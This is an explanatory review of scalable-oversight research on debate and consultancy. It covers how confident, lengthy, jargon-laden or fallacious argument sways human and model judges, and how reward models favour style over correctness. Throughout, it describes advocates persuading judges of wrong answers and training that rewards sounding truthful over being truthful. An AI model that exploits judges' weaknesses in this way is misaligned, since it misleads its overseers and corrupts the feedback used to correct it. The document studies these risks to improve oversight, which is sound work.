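# How confident, fluent and expert-sounding argument misleads judges in AI oversight

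## Debate, consultancy and what makes a cue misleading

Scalable oversight is the study of how people, or weaker AI systems, can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two of its protocols, debate and consultancy, rely on argument. In debate, two advocates defend opposing answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. In consultancy, a single advocate argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. The judge knows less than the advocates and has to decide mostly from what they write. If the judge is swayed by how confident, long or polished the writing is, an advocate can persuade the judge of a wrong answer.

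A judge who could check the answer alone would need neither debate nor consultancy. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, gave several reasons why people often cannot. Bias interferes with people's reasoning, and they may lack the necessary knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, may take knowledge of both medicine and law, and some questions need more specialisms than any one person has. Other questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more computation than a person can manage. Irving and Askell expected the difficulty to grow because advanced systems may give answers that "sound plausible but are wrong in nonobvious ways". This can happen without any intent to deceive, since a system that learns from human verdicts might have no standard of truth other than which answers people call best.

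Judges' verdicts matter because developers train models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second rates highly. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge supplies the ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) write in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training teaches models to sound truthful whether or not they are. The problem also arises in ordinary use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

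### How the protocols run

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a human judge names the winner. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of the passport can still follow the exchange. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

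Michael and colleagues turned the game into an experiment with people in every role. The questions concern science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. The debaters can read the story and the judge cannot. Each question comes with two answers, one of them right, and chance decides which debater defends which. A session goes like this:

1. The judge reads the question and states how probable each answer seems.
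2. Both debaters write opening statements without seeing each other's.
3. The judge comments, asks questions and updates the probabilities, and then each debater replies in turn.
4. After any round the judge can stop, and the latest probabilities become the verdict.

A debater has 750 characters per turn, of which 250 can be quotation from the story. The software highlights genuine quotations so that the judge knows they come from the story. It also holds back each speech until both debaters have finished, because the one defending the wrong answer often took longer and the judge could have guessed the right answer from the delay.

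The judge's score is log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Ignoring the small penalty for extra rounds, a judge who stays at 50% scores −1, one who puts 90% on the right answer scores about −0.15, and one who puts 90% on the wrong answer scores about −3.3. Judges score best on average by reporting what they believe. A debater's score is log₂ of the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer, so the truth affects the debater's score only through the judge.

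Consultancy has a judge and two answers, as in debate, but only one advocate, the consultant. The consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, and gets twice the space a debater does so that the judge can receive as much text per round as in a debate. There is no opponent to point out a passage the consultant didn't quote.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used large language models as advocates and both people and models as judges. Their debaters received nearly identical prompts apart from the assigned answer, and reasoned in a scratchpad hidden from the judge. Each session had three rounds. They limited each speech to 150 words for a debater or 300 for a consultant, partly because model judges tended to favour longer arguments. For consultancy, they ran each question twice,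 once for each answer, and averaged the judge's accuracy.

Assigning sides at random makes the results easy to interpret, but it is a harsh test of consultancy because the consultant must defend a false answer half the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. They added open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it chooses, and open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have given anyway and its opponent defends the other. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of human overseers, uses only open consultancy.

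In all these experiments the researchers have an answer key, so they can count how often the judge was right. In training there may be no key, and the judge's verdict becomes the reward. Khan and colleagues therefore measure an advocate's persuasiveness by how often the judge picks its answer, which does not require knowing which answer is true. This makes the measure attractive for supervising systems that go beyond human knowledge, but it also means that an advocate can raise its score through style.

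### Style and substance

A style cue is a feature of how an advocate presents an argument, as distinct from the evidence and reasoning in it. One way to tell them apart is to rewrite the argument while keeping its evidence and inferences the same, so that anything that changes is style.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, separated content from style in debates between language models about who committed the crime in a detective story. A content plan specifies what each speech should argue and which facts it should use, and a style plan specifies how the model should express it. In the jargon condition, they kept the content plan and had the model write in technical, legalistic or professional-sounding language that adds no information. They used jargon for the side accusing the real culprit in some versions and for the side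 accusing an innocent suspect in others, so they could distinguish the effect of the wording from the effect of being right.

The effect of length is harder to isolate because the wordier speeches in the same study also contain one additional supporting reason. A judge who prefers them may be responding to that reason as much as to the extra words.

Confidence can also be either a claim or a matter of tone. "I am certain" describes the speaker's evidence, and Irving and colleagues suggested using such statements when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence. Debaters could state how confident they are in each piece, and an opponent could then attack a weak one only if the debater had overstated it. An opponent can show that a stated level of confidence is wrong, but has much less to refute when a speaker just sounds sure throughout a speech.

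### When a cue carries information

Relying on style can be perfectly sensible. Someone who cannot read an X-ray may do well to notice whether the radiologist hesitates. How much such a cue is worth depends on its likelihood ratio:

P(cue | right) / P(cue | wrong)

A cue's likelihood ratio is how often the cue appears when the adviser is right, divided by how often it appears when the adviser is wrong. By Bayes' rule, a judge who notices the cue should multiply their prior odds that the adviser is right by this ratio.

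In an invented case, a hundred advisers each give an answer, and fifty of them are right. Right advisers sound sure 80% of the time and wrong ones 40% of the time, so 40 right advisers and 20 wrong ones sound sure. The ratio for a sure tone is 2, which moves the odds that a sure adviser is right from even to two to one, a 67% chance. Only 10 right advisers hesitate, against 30 wrong ones, so a hesitant adviser is right 25% of the time. A judge who accepts the sure advisers and rejects the hesitant ones gets 70 of the 100 verdicts correct without understanding the subject.

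Now suppose all hundred advisers are rewarded for winning the judge's approval, and all of them learn to sound sure. The cue now appears 100% of the time whether the adviser is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the chance that the adviser is right stays at 50%. A judge who still answers 67% is using a ratio that no longer holds. The cue has become misleading because it moves the verdict without indicating which answer is correct. Under the scoring rule of Michael and colleagues, again ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, this judge averages about −1.08, slightly worse than the −1 a judge would get by ignoring the advisers and staying at 50%. Before the training, a judge who relied on tone in the same way would have averaged about −0.88.

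In a debate, the judge can compare how sure the two sides sound. With the original, untrained advisers, and assuming that neither one's tone affects the other's, the right debater would sound sure and the wrong one hesitant in 48% of pairings, while the reverse would happen in 8%. If the judge started at even odds, hearing one sure and one hesitant debater would therefore raise the probability that the sure one is right to 86%. If both sound sure, their tone favors neither side, so two equally polished debaters do little harm by their polish. The danger in debate comes when one side is more polished for reasons unrelated to being right. In a consultancy, the judge hears only one adviser and must rely on experience from elsewhere to estimate how much more often people sound sure when they are right than when they are wrong. That experience may come from a lifetime of dealing with people who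 had no particular reason to perform.

### How assigned sides and training for approval break the link

When an adviser's tone does track truth, it does so because the adviser looks into a question, comes to believe an answer and sounds about as sure as the evidence warrants. Better evidence makes the adviser both surer and more often right.

Random assignment breaks this link, because the advocate is given an answer and told to persuade, and its tone follows from that instruction. Some signs of which side is wrong can remain. A debater with the wrong answer has less in the story worth quoting, and human debaters were slower when defending wrong answers. But because both sides get nearly identical prompts, there is little reason to expect the wrong side to sound much less sure.

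Language models seem able to rate themselves the likely winner on either side of a debate. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions and asked each model, after every speech, for a private estimate of its chance of winning. The estimates averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances at 75% or more, though only one could win. In a separate set of debates between copies of the same model, the researchers told the debaters that their chance was exactly 50%, but the average estimate still rose from 50% to 57.1%. These results suggest that a model's confidence in its case would be a poor guide to which case deserves to win. They are not evidence about tone or correctness, because the ratings were private and the motions had no factual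 answer key.

When the advocate chooses its own answer, its tone can again reflect what it believes, but a model can argue sincerely for a false belief. Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Accuracy figures can hide this. If a consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge who accepts everything it says is also right 90% of the time, but can't tell which answers are wrong. Training on such verdicts would reinforce the consultant's mistakes along with its correct answers.

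Training for approval can break the link between sounding sure and being right, even when nobody assigns the model a side. Training makes the features of arguments that the judge approves more common. If a sure tone wins extra approval for right and wrong answers alike, the probability of a sure tone rises towards 100% for both, and the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. The ratio could even drop below 1 if advocates with poor evidence come to use a sure tone more than advocates with good evidence, and sounding sure would then be evidence against an answer. Liu and colleagues mention length, persuasiveness and agreement with the rater's own views as features that preference judgments can reward in place of correctness.

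Debate can counteract bad arguments because an opponent is rewarded for exposing them. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that this training made judges more accurate. Experiments are needed to determine whether training has this effect or leads to judge hacking, where advocates win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors.

### The worry in 2018 and 2019

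Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, acknowledged that training AI to be convincing resembles training it to deceive, under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They considered rewarding both agents whenever both are honest. They kept the competition because no one has a prior definition of honesty to build into the reward, and agents that no longer compete could agree on false statements that sound consistent. They hoped that, between agents playing as well as possible, being convincing would mean bringing out subtle arguments and counterpoints "rather than misleading salesmanship".

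Debate's proposers acknowledged that judges might undermine it. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. The rules also ask judges to treat one exposed flaw as decisive even if the debater made other points, which is unnatural. If a debater makes an emotionally convincing point and a duller one, and the opponent shows that the duller one was misleading, the judge may still believe the first. A debater who expects to lose also has reason to gamble on a misleading statement.

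The paper proves that, with perfect play, debate before a judge of limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory. The proof assumes a judging procedure chosen to suit the problem. A person whose verdict shifts with the wording may be following a different procedure, so the proof does not guarantee that debate will work with such a judge.

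A year later, Irving and Askell focused on the judge's role. When debaters are trained only to win, they wrote, the judge's rewards are the only incentive for truthfulness, so debate amplifies the judge's strengths and weaknesses. It helps a strong judge reason beyond their own ability, but with a weak judge, the best debaters might be those most skilled at exploiting the weakness, and they would win with convincing arguments for wrong answers. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they called this only an intuition and did not claim to know which side of the threshold people are on.

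They proposed experiments with human debaters, because language models of the time could not debate, and set two conditions that bear directly on style. The debaters must be good at winning, because honesty could beat unpractised liars only because they argue badly. The experiment must also remove "tells", such as tone of voice, eye contact or the extra time it takes to make up a lie, which could help a judge catch a person but be absent in an AI. They also asked whether restricting debaters to certain styles would make debates easier to judge. Calm, factual statements seemed to them the natural choice, but they acknowledged that people might judge emotional debates better.

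## How often judges accept wrong arguments, and why

Michael and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that Irving and Askell had asked for, with debaters who were good at winning. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In earlier experiments on the same set of story questions, debates of only one or two turns had not made judges significantly more accurate. In this experiment, judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates between people, but only 74% of 96 consultancies with a single human consultant. The researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key.

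When a practised consultant with no opponent argued for the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time. If consultants argued for right and wrong answers equally often, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges were correct about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest. Judges could therefore tell honest consultants from dishonest ones to some extent.

Judges in consultancy were also overconfident. On the logarithmic scale that Michael and colleagues used, they averaged −1.24, while a judge who stayed at 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. Without the penalty for extra rounds, which accounts for 0.15 to 0.2 points, they would still have averaged about −1.05. A judge who is right 74% of the time and always states 74% confidence would average −0.83, and the difference is due to misplaced confidence. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, although they too were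 overconfident when they stated more than 90% confidence.

In 2023, GPT-4 was much worse at lying than the students. When it was the advocate, human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. In consultancies, they did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%), perhaps because it lied so clumsily that they could tell which answer it had been assigned. Michael and colleagues take the difference between GPT-4 and human advocates as a sign that, as advocates become more skilled, accuracy rises in debate and falls in consultancy. That comparison is weak because neither GPT-4 figure differs significantly from the human one, and the researchers added consultancy and GPT-4 only in the last months of data collection.

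### What happens when advocates become more persuasive

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of skill more directly by making the same model more or less persuasive. Their main method was best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N versions of a speech and a second model, which like the judge cannot see the story, picks the version it rates most persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions, human judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies, and model judges in 76% and 54%. Without any arguments, human judges were right 60% of the time and model judges 48%.

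The 54% is close to what pure credulity would earn. A model that believed every consultant would have scored exactly 50%.

To see how judge accuracy changes with persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection, and rated them by how often they won. The higher a debater's rating, the more often the judge was right when two copies of that debater argued against each other. Every model argued more persuasively for the right answer than for the wrong one, and the gap widened as debaters became stronger. With consultants, judges became less accurate as the consultants won more often, because selection helped those arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that ordinary training had already made the models good at defending correct answers and bad at defending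 incorrect ones, which left more room to improve at defending incorrect answers. In a debate, selection also helps the debater who is wrong, but it strengthens the opponent as well, who can expose the error.

Those trends come from model judges. A smaller test with human judges and two weaker advocates, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, found the same pattern. The weaker models misled fewer people as consultants than GPT-4-Turbo did, and their debates were less useful to judges. None of this involved retraining the advocates. Their finished speeches were only selected for persuasiveness, which is mild pressure compared with thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning.

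Persistent questioning gave judges some protection against wrong arguments. When Khan and colleagues extended consultancies to as many as six rounds, consultants became less persuasive whether they argued for the right or the wrong answer, and the judge's accuracy rose. They think a model judge that keeps asking questions becomes less inclined to agree with the consultant. Extra rounds of debate did not improve accuracy, and GPT-3.5 became markedly less accurate after the second round.

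### When the judge can see everything

In both experiments the judge could not read the story, so even one verified quotation helped it a lot. Kenton and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the judge has all the information but is less able than the advocates. They used models in every role and nine sets of questions. In three sets, only the advocates could read the accompanying article. The judge saw everything the advocates saw in the other six, which covered mathematics, logic, science and images.

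Debate beat consultancy on text questions both with and without a hidden article. On questions with a hidden article, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, also did better with debate than when left alone with the question. On questions without one, GPT-3.5 gained a little, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no statistically significant gain, and Gemma 7B did worse after reading a debate than before, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. Judges were again more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but the effect was smaller than in Khan and colleagues' experiment and hardly visible when there was no hidden article.

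Kenton and colleagues also tested consultants that chose their own answer. These consultants chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden article and on 84% of the text questions without one. Judges were less accurate when a consultant had chosen a wrong answer than when it had been assigned one, probably because a model's own mistakes fall on the hardest questions, which the judge also finds difficult. Experiments with assigned sides may therefore understate how convincing an adviser's honest mistakes are. Adding an opponent helped a great deal in these cases, but judges of open debates also rejected more correct answers.

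### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates had few prior views about the obscure science fiction stories being debated, and nearly always started close to 50%. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people do have views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about it and half with sceptical ones, and gave them claims that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o argued with access to reference sources, either as two opposing debaters or as a consultant with a randomly assigned side. Judges said whether the claim was true, and how sure they were, before and after three rounds.

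Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy left it slightly lower, at 60.0% after 61.4%. The averages for consultancy mix two opposite movements, which become clear when the consultant disagreed with the judge's first answer:

- Of the judges who began wrong and met a correct consultant, 74.7% changed to the right answer.
- Of the judges who began right and met a wrong consultant, 50.7% changed to the wrong answer.

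A consultant arguing for the wrong answer persuaded about half of the judges who began with a correct belief to abandon it, and 60.5% of those with mainstream beliefs. A consultant arguing for the correct answer was more persuasive, but not by a wide margin. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy but rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after debate. Sceptical judges became more accurate under both protocols, and for them debate's advantage was not statistically significant.

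Consultancy could also make people more certain of a mistake. Among mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% with a consultant and by 9.9% with debaters. Rahman and colleagues conclude that consultancy tends to raise confidence whether or not the judge is correct, though the increase among judges who stayed wrong was significant only in the mainstream group. They also report Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges' average after consultancies.

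### Answering when one knows and deferring when one does not

When people cannot evaluate an argument, it is easiest to trust the adviser. *Confirmation bias* examines how far this habit explains results that look like good oversight. It revisits transcripts from a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people chatting with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues had attributed the improvement to tactics such as cross-examining the model.

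On the factual questions, the transcripts suggest that people answered by themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. People did best when they did not talk to the model at all. Conversations that ended in a correct answer averaged 4.5 turns from the person, against 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one, and each additional turn was associated with a 7% drop in the odds of being right. Harder questions could also have led to longer conversations, and the researchers say only that the strategy may explain part of the gain. Questions about long stories showed no such pattern, which is consistent with this explanation because participants had no time to read the stories and so had little knowledge of their own.

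The strategy can beat both partners without anyone assessing an argument. Suppose a person knows the answers to a share k of the questions, and the model is right with probability m on any question. Answering when one knows and deferring otherwise gives an accuracy of

k + (1 − k)m

If a person knows the answers to 20% of two-choice questions (k) and defers on the rest to a model that is right 75% of the time (m), the pair gets 80% right. The model alone gets 75%, and the person alone, guessing on unfamiliar questions, gets 60%. The pair's five-point gain over the model comes entirely from questions the person could answer and the model got wrong. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the gain is zero, and the person catches none of the model's errors. In an assigned consultancy, where half the consultants are wrong, deferring on unfamiliar questions is no more accurate than guessing.

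The researchers then tried questions that few people could answer unaided, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The longer version of *Confirmation bias* describes the first of two experiments, in which 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time. People were right 55% of the time before the conversation, barely above chance, and 71% with the model's help, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers. The probability they gave to the model's answer being right rose from about 53% before the conversation to 81% afterwards.

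Participants moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, and in 72 conversations they reached the right answer even though the model had initially favoured the wrong one. In 20 of those, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer and argued for it throughout the conversation. In 40 others, the person drew out contradictions or pieced together the answer by asking in different ways. Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were no more accurate overall than the other half, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

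The second experiment gave people more time and let them check the answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half received a list of research questions from GPT-4 to help them test its answer. The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer.

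Researching GPT-4's answers made people more confident in them even when they were wrong. Confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so people were learning something. Their notes suggest that confidence in wrong answers rose because many people treated a failure to find any contradiction as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and wrongly concluded that the AI must be correct.

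The less likely a search is to expose a wrong answer, the less a judge's confidence should rise when it finds nothing. Suppose that 75% of answers are right, and that 20 minutes of research contradicts 30% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Finding no contradiction should then raise a judge's confidence in an answer from 75% to 81%. A judge who goes up to 95% is acting as if the search would have exposed 84% of the wrong answers. There was little reason to expect that here, since experts who reviewed the research questions GPT-4 had supplied for its wrong answers thought that only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert to the truth.

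These people knew that GPT-4 was usually right, which gave them a reason to defer to it regardless of how it writes. Its prose may also have strengthened their trust, but everyone read the answers in GPT-4's original wording, so the experiment cannot show whether plainer or more hesitant wording would have reduced that trust.

### What the researchers found in the wrong verdicts

Michael et al. and Khan et al. each read the sessions in which a human judge chose wrongly and tagged each wrong verdict with its apparent causes. A verdict could have several. The figures below are percentages of wrong verdicts, and a dash means the tag did not exist or did not apply.

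| Apparent cause | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Michael and colleagues: debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a wrong consultant | 52 | – | 74 | – |
| Advocate for the right answer used evidence poorly | 20 | 46 | 13 | 67 |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 20 | 38 | 11 | 25 |
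| Judge relied on a false intuition | 24 | 29 | 3 | 5 |
| Debater for the right answer did not respond to the opponent | 0 | 21 | – | 26 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 8 | 25 | – | – |
| Judge believed a wrong consultant without plausible evidence | – | – | 14 | – |
| Judge decided on superficial behaviour | 8 | 13 | – | – |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8 | 8 | – | – |

Missing evidence is by far the most common problem in consultancy. Human consultants left out the passages that would have hurt their case, even though they quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did (402 characters against 362). Judges asked for contrary evidence and sometimes got it, but usually they had to interpret its absence, which is difficult because an honest consultant may have none to show. Drawing conclusions from missing evidence also misled the freelancers searching the web.

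In debate, judges most often accept a wrong argument because the other debater argued poorly for the right answer. Often that debater did not quote a passage in the story that would have settled the question, or repeated an old quotation instead. In Khan and colleagues' debates, 26% of the wrong verdicts also concerned answers that were hard to demonstrate with any quotation. Michael and colleagues expect better debaters to make fewer such mistakes but also to argue better for wrong answers, so the net effect is uncertain.

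Some judges had what they needed but did not use it. This was common in debates, where Michael and colleagues also found that many judges stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Model judges also fail this way. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. Twelve were formal logic problems, and in 11 of those the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. The other twelve came from a test built around popular misconceptions. In six, the wrong side exploited an ambiguous question. In two more, the wrong side got an inattentive judge to focus on only part of the question.

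Few errors were tagged as due to style. Michael and colleagues attribute 8% of the errors in each protocol to rhetoric and style. They attribute another 8% in consultancy and 13% in debate to superficial behaviour, which they describe as giving too much weight to the honest debater's style. Each protocol had about 25 wrong verdicts, so each percentage represents two or three cases. Khan and colleagues had no tag for style. Their closest tag, excessive trust, covers 14% of the consultancy errors, or about 14 of roughly 100, in which the judge went along with a wrong consultant who had offered no plausible evidence. A confident manner could explain those errors, but so could a general belief that the model knows best.

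Style may matter more than these two analyses suggest. A tag such as "missing evidence" records what the judge lacked, but a judge who lacks evidence can stay near 50%, and the tag does not identify what moved these judges to the wrong answer instead. The researchers worked from transcripts and participants' written accounts of their decisions, and people who respond to a confident tone may not notice its effect on them. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 81% of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotations, but this is only the judges' own view of what influenced them. Both analyses also cover only wrong verdicts. Testing whether a polished manner misleads would also require counting how often it accompanied right verdicts.

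Rahman and colleagues had two language models label the persuasion strategies in their COVID-19 sessions. Citing conflicting evidence was the most common, appearing in about two-thirds of debates and roughly half of consultancies, while appeals to emotion, rapport and personal stories were rare. Consultants arguing the wrong side used much the same mix as those arguing the right side, with slightly more appeals to critical thinking. So the wrong consultants who changed so many minds did it with arguments that looked like evidence. The labels describe the kind of argument, not how confident or technical it sounded.

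Khan and colleagues came closest to separating evidence from its presentation. They had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates and consultancies that used quotations alone, prose alone, or the usual mixture of the two. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with prose alone, where an advocate for the wrong answer could make things up. Adding prose to the quotations lowered accuracy in both debate and consultancy because it helped the side that was wrong. But the prose also contained the advocate's interpretation of each quotation and sometimes false statements about the story. Removing the prose removed these along with any confident or polished wording, so the test cannot show how much the wording alone contributed.

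## Experiments that change the style and keep the evidence

Ordinary transcripts cannot isolate the effect of wording, because the side with better wording may also have better evidence. Experiments avoid this problem by rewriting one side's argument in a different style and keeping its evidence the same, but the result depends heavily on which side is rewritten.

### Why the style has to change sides

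Suppose that judges pick the right answer 60% of the time when both sides write plainly, and that a certain style makes whichever side uses it 9 points more likely to win. These invented figures give the following results:

| Side using the style | Judge accuracy | Styled side wins |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60% | – |
| The right side | 69% | 69% |
| The wrong side | 51% | 49% |
| Average of the last two rows | 60% | 59% |

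When each side is given the style equally often, the styled side wins 59% of the time, although it would win half the time if the style had no effect. Average accuracy is 60% with or without the style, so a researcher who looked only at that figure might conclude that the style does nothing.

If only the wrong side uses the style, a fall in accuracy from 60% to 51% could mean that judges are attracted to the style, or that it makes the debate harder to follow and they guess more. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment can also include debates in which only the right side uses the style. Accuracy should rise in those debates if judges are attracted to the style, and fall if it confuses them.

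If R is the judges' accuracy when the right side uses the style, W their accuracy when the wrong side does, and N their accuracy when neither does, then

pull towards the style = (R − W) / 2

change in accuracy = (R + W) / 2 − N

In the example, the pull is 9 points and accuracy does not change. A style that only confused judges, leaving them 55% accurate whichever side used it, would have no pull but would lower accuracy by 5 points. Advocates trained on the verdicts would learn to use a style that has pull, even if average accuracy did not change.

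*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind for reward models, the models that predict human ratings in RLHF. Each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and each response has three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of one with every version of the other gives nine comparisons. The better response is longer or more heavily formatted in three of these, the worse response in another three, and the two have the same style in the rest. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model at the time, chose the better response about 70% of the time overall, but only 46.6% of the time when the worse response was longer or more heavily formatted.

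A newer reward model shows the same weakness. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained one from Google's Gemma 2 9B on a public set of preferences. It was right 87.6% of the time when style favoured the better response, 70.6% when the styles matched and 42.4% when style favoured the worse one. The overall score of 66.9% doesn't show the pull of style, which was 22.6 points (half the gap between 87.6% and 42.4%). Style differences also lowered accuracy somewhat, from 70.6% when the styles matched to an average of 65.0% when they didn't.

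These comparisons also change some of the content. GPT-4o wrote the short versions by summarising the long ones, which cut the better responses to chat questions from about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) to 40. A model that prefers a long wrong answer to a short right one may partly be responding to explanations that the summary left out.

### Four mysteries in 68 versions

Liu and colleagues used the balanced design with human judges in their detective-story debates. They chose four short mysteries with known solutions, about a missing quarterback, a diamond necklace, a briefcase stolen on a train and a school trophy. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect. To choose the innocent suspect, they used votes from readers of the website where the mysteries appeared, and took the one with the most guilty votes after subtracting innocent votes. The judges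 saw only the debate, not the story.

Each side speaks three times. It first recounts facts that suit its case, then makes its accusation, and finally rebuts the other side. A language model wrote one plain debate per story, working from a numbered list of the story's sentences so that neither side could invent evidence. For each manipulation, the model then rewrote one side's accusation and rebuttal. The opening speeches and everything the other side said stayed the same. With two versions of each manipulation for each side, the total is

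4 stories × (1 plain debate + 4 manipulations × 2 sides × 2 versions) = 68 debates

The four manipulations were:

- **Jargon.** The speaker describes ordinary facts in legal, forensic or technical terms. In the sample given to the model, a discrepancy in a witness's account becomes "a localized temporal inconsistency rather than a system-wide credibility failure".
- **Verbosity.** The speaker adds a further supporting reason, with its own facts and an explanation of why they matter.
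- **Anchoring.** The speaker presents one incriminating interpretation as the starting point and returns to it in the rebuttal, so that the judge measures later evidence against it.
- **Fallacies.** The speaker uses the same facts but connects them to the conclusion with one of seven faulty inferences, such as exaggerating the opponent's claim before attacking it or pretending that only two explanations exist.

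Four hundred people completed the study through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Liu and colleagues excluded two who failed a simple question about the story and 29 who had read faster than 400 words a minute, leaving 369 judges. Of these, 72 read a plain debate and 297 read a manipulated one. Each judged a single debate and received $4.50, plus $0.50 for naming the side that accused the real culprit. They had to open the speeches in order and wait through a short countdown on each before they could vote.

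### How much the verdicts moved

The analysis calls the first speaker side A and the second side B, and predicts p, the probability that a judge picks side A. Its one predictor, X, is +1 if side A's speeches are manipulated, −1 if side B's are, and 0 in a plain debate:

log[p / (1 − p)] = α + βX

α captures any general preference for side A, and β captures the pull of the manipulation. X records which side has the manipulation, regardless of which side is right, so gains for the culprit's accuser and gains for the rival's accuser both count towards β instead of cancelling out. A positive β means judges move towards the side with the manipulation. The fitted values were 0.448 for α and 0.366 for β. Under the fitted model, side A wins 69.3% of the time when it has the manipulation and 52.0% of the time when side B has it.

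The pooled shift is half of that difference, or 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). Liu and colleagues had preregistered the prediction of a shift.

Overall accuracy would not have shown the effect, as in the invented example. The study's published counts imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the culprit's accuser had the manipulation and about 43% of the time when the rival's accuser had it. Their combined accuracy was 51.5%, almost the same as the 51.4% in plain debates.

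By those figures, the judges were also close to guessing, with or without the manipulation, and undecided judges are easy to sway. In the human debates about science fiction stories, where judges were right 84% of the time, the same change of 0.366 in the log-odds would make a difference of about 5 percentage points instead of 9. This estimate assumes that β stays the same when judges have better evidence, such as verified quotations, which is unknown.

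The estimates for individual manipulations are much less certain, because each rests on about a fifth of the judges.

| Manipulation | Judges | Shift towards the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |

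None of the four estimates is statistically significant alone. The smallest p-value is 0.209 after correcting for running four tests. The estimates are too close together to rank, and a test for any difference among them gave a p-value of 0.956. The study provides evidence that these manipulations, taken together, swayed the judges, but it doesn't show which of them did.

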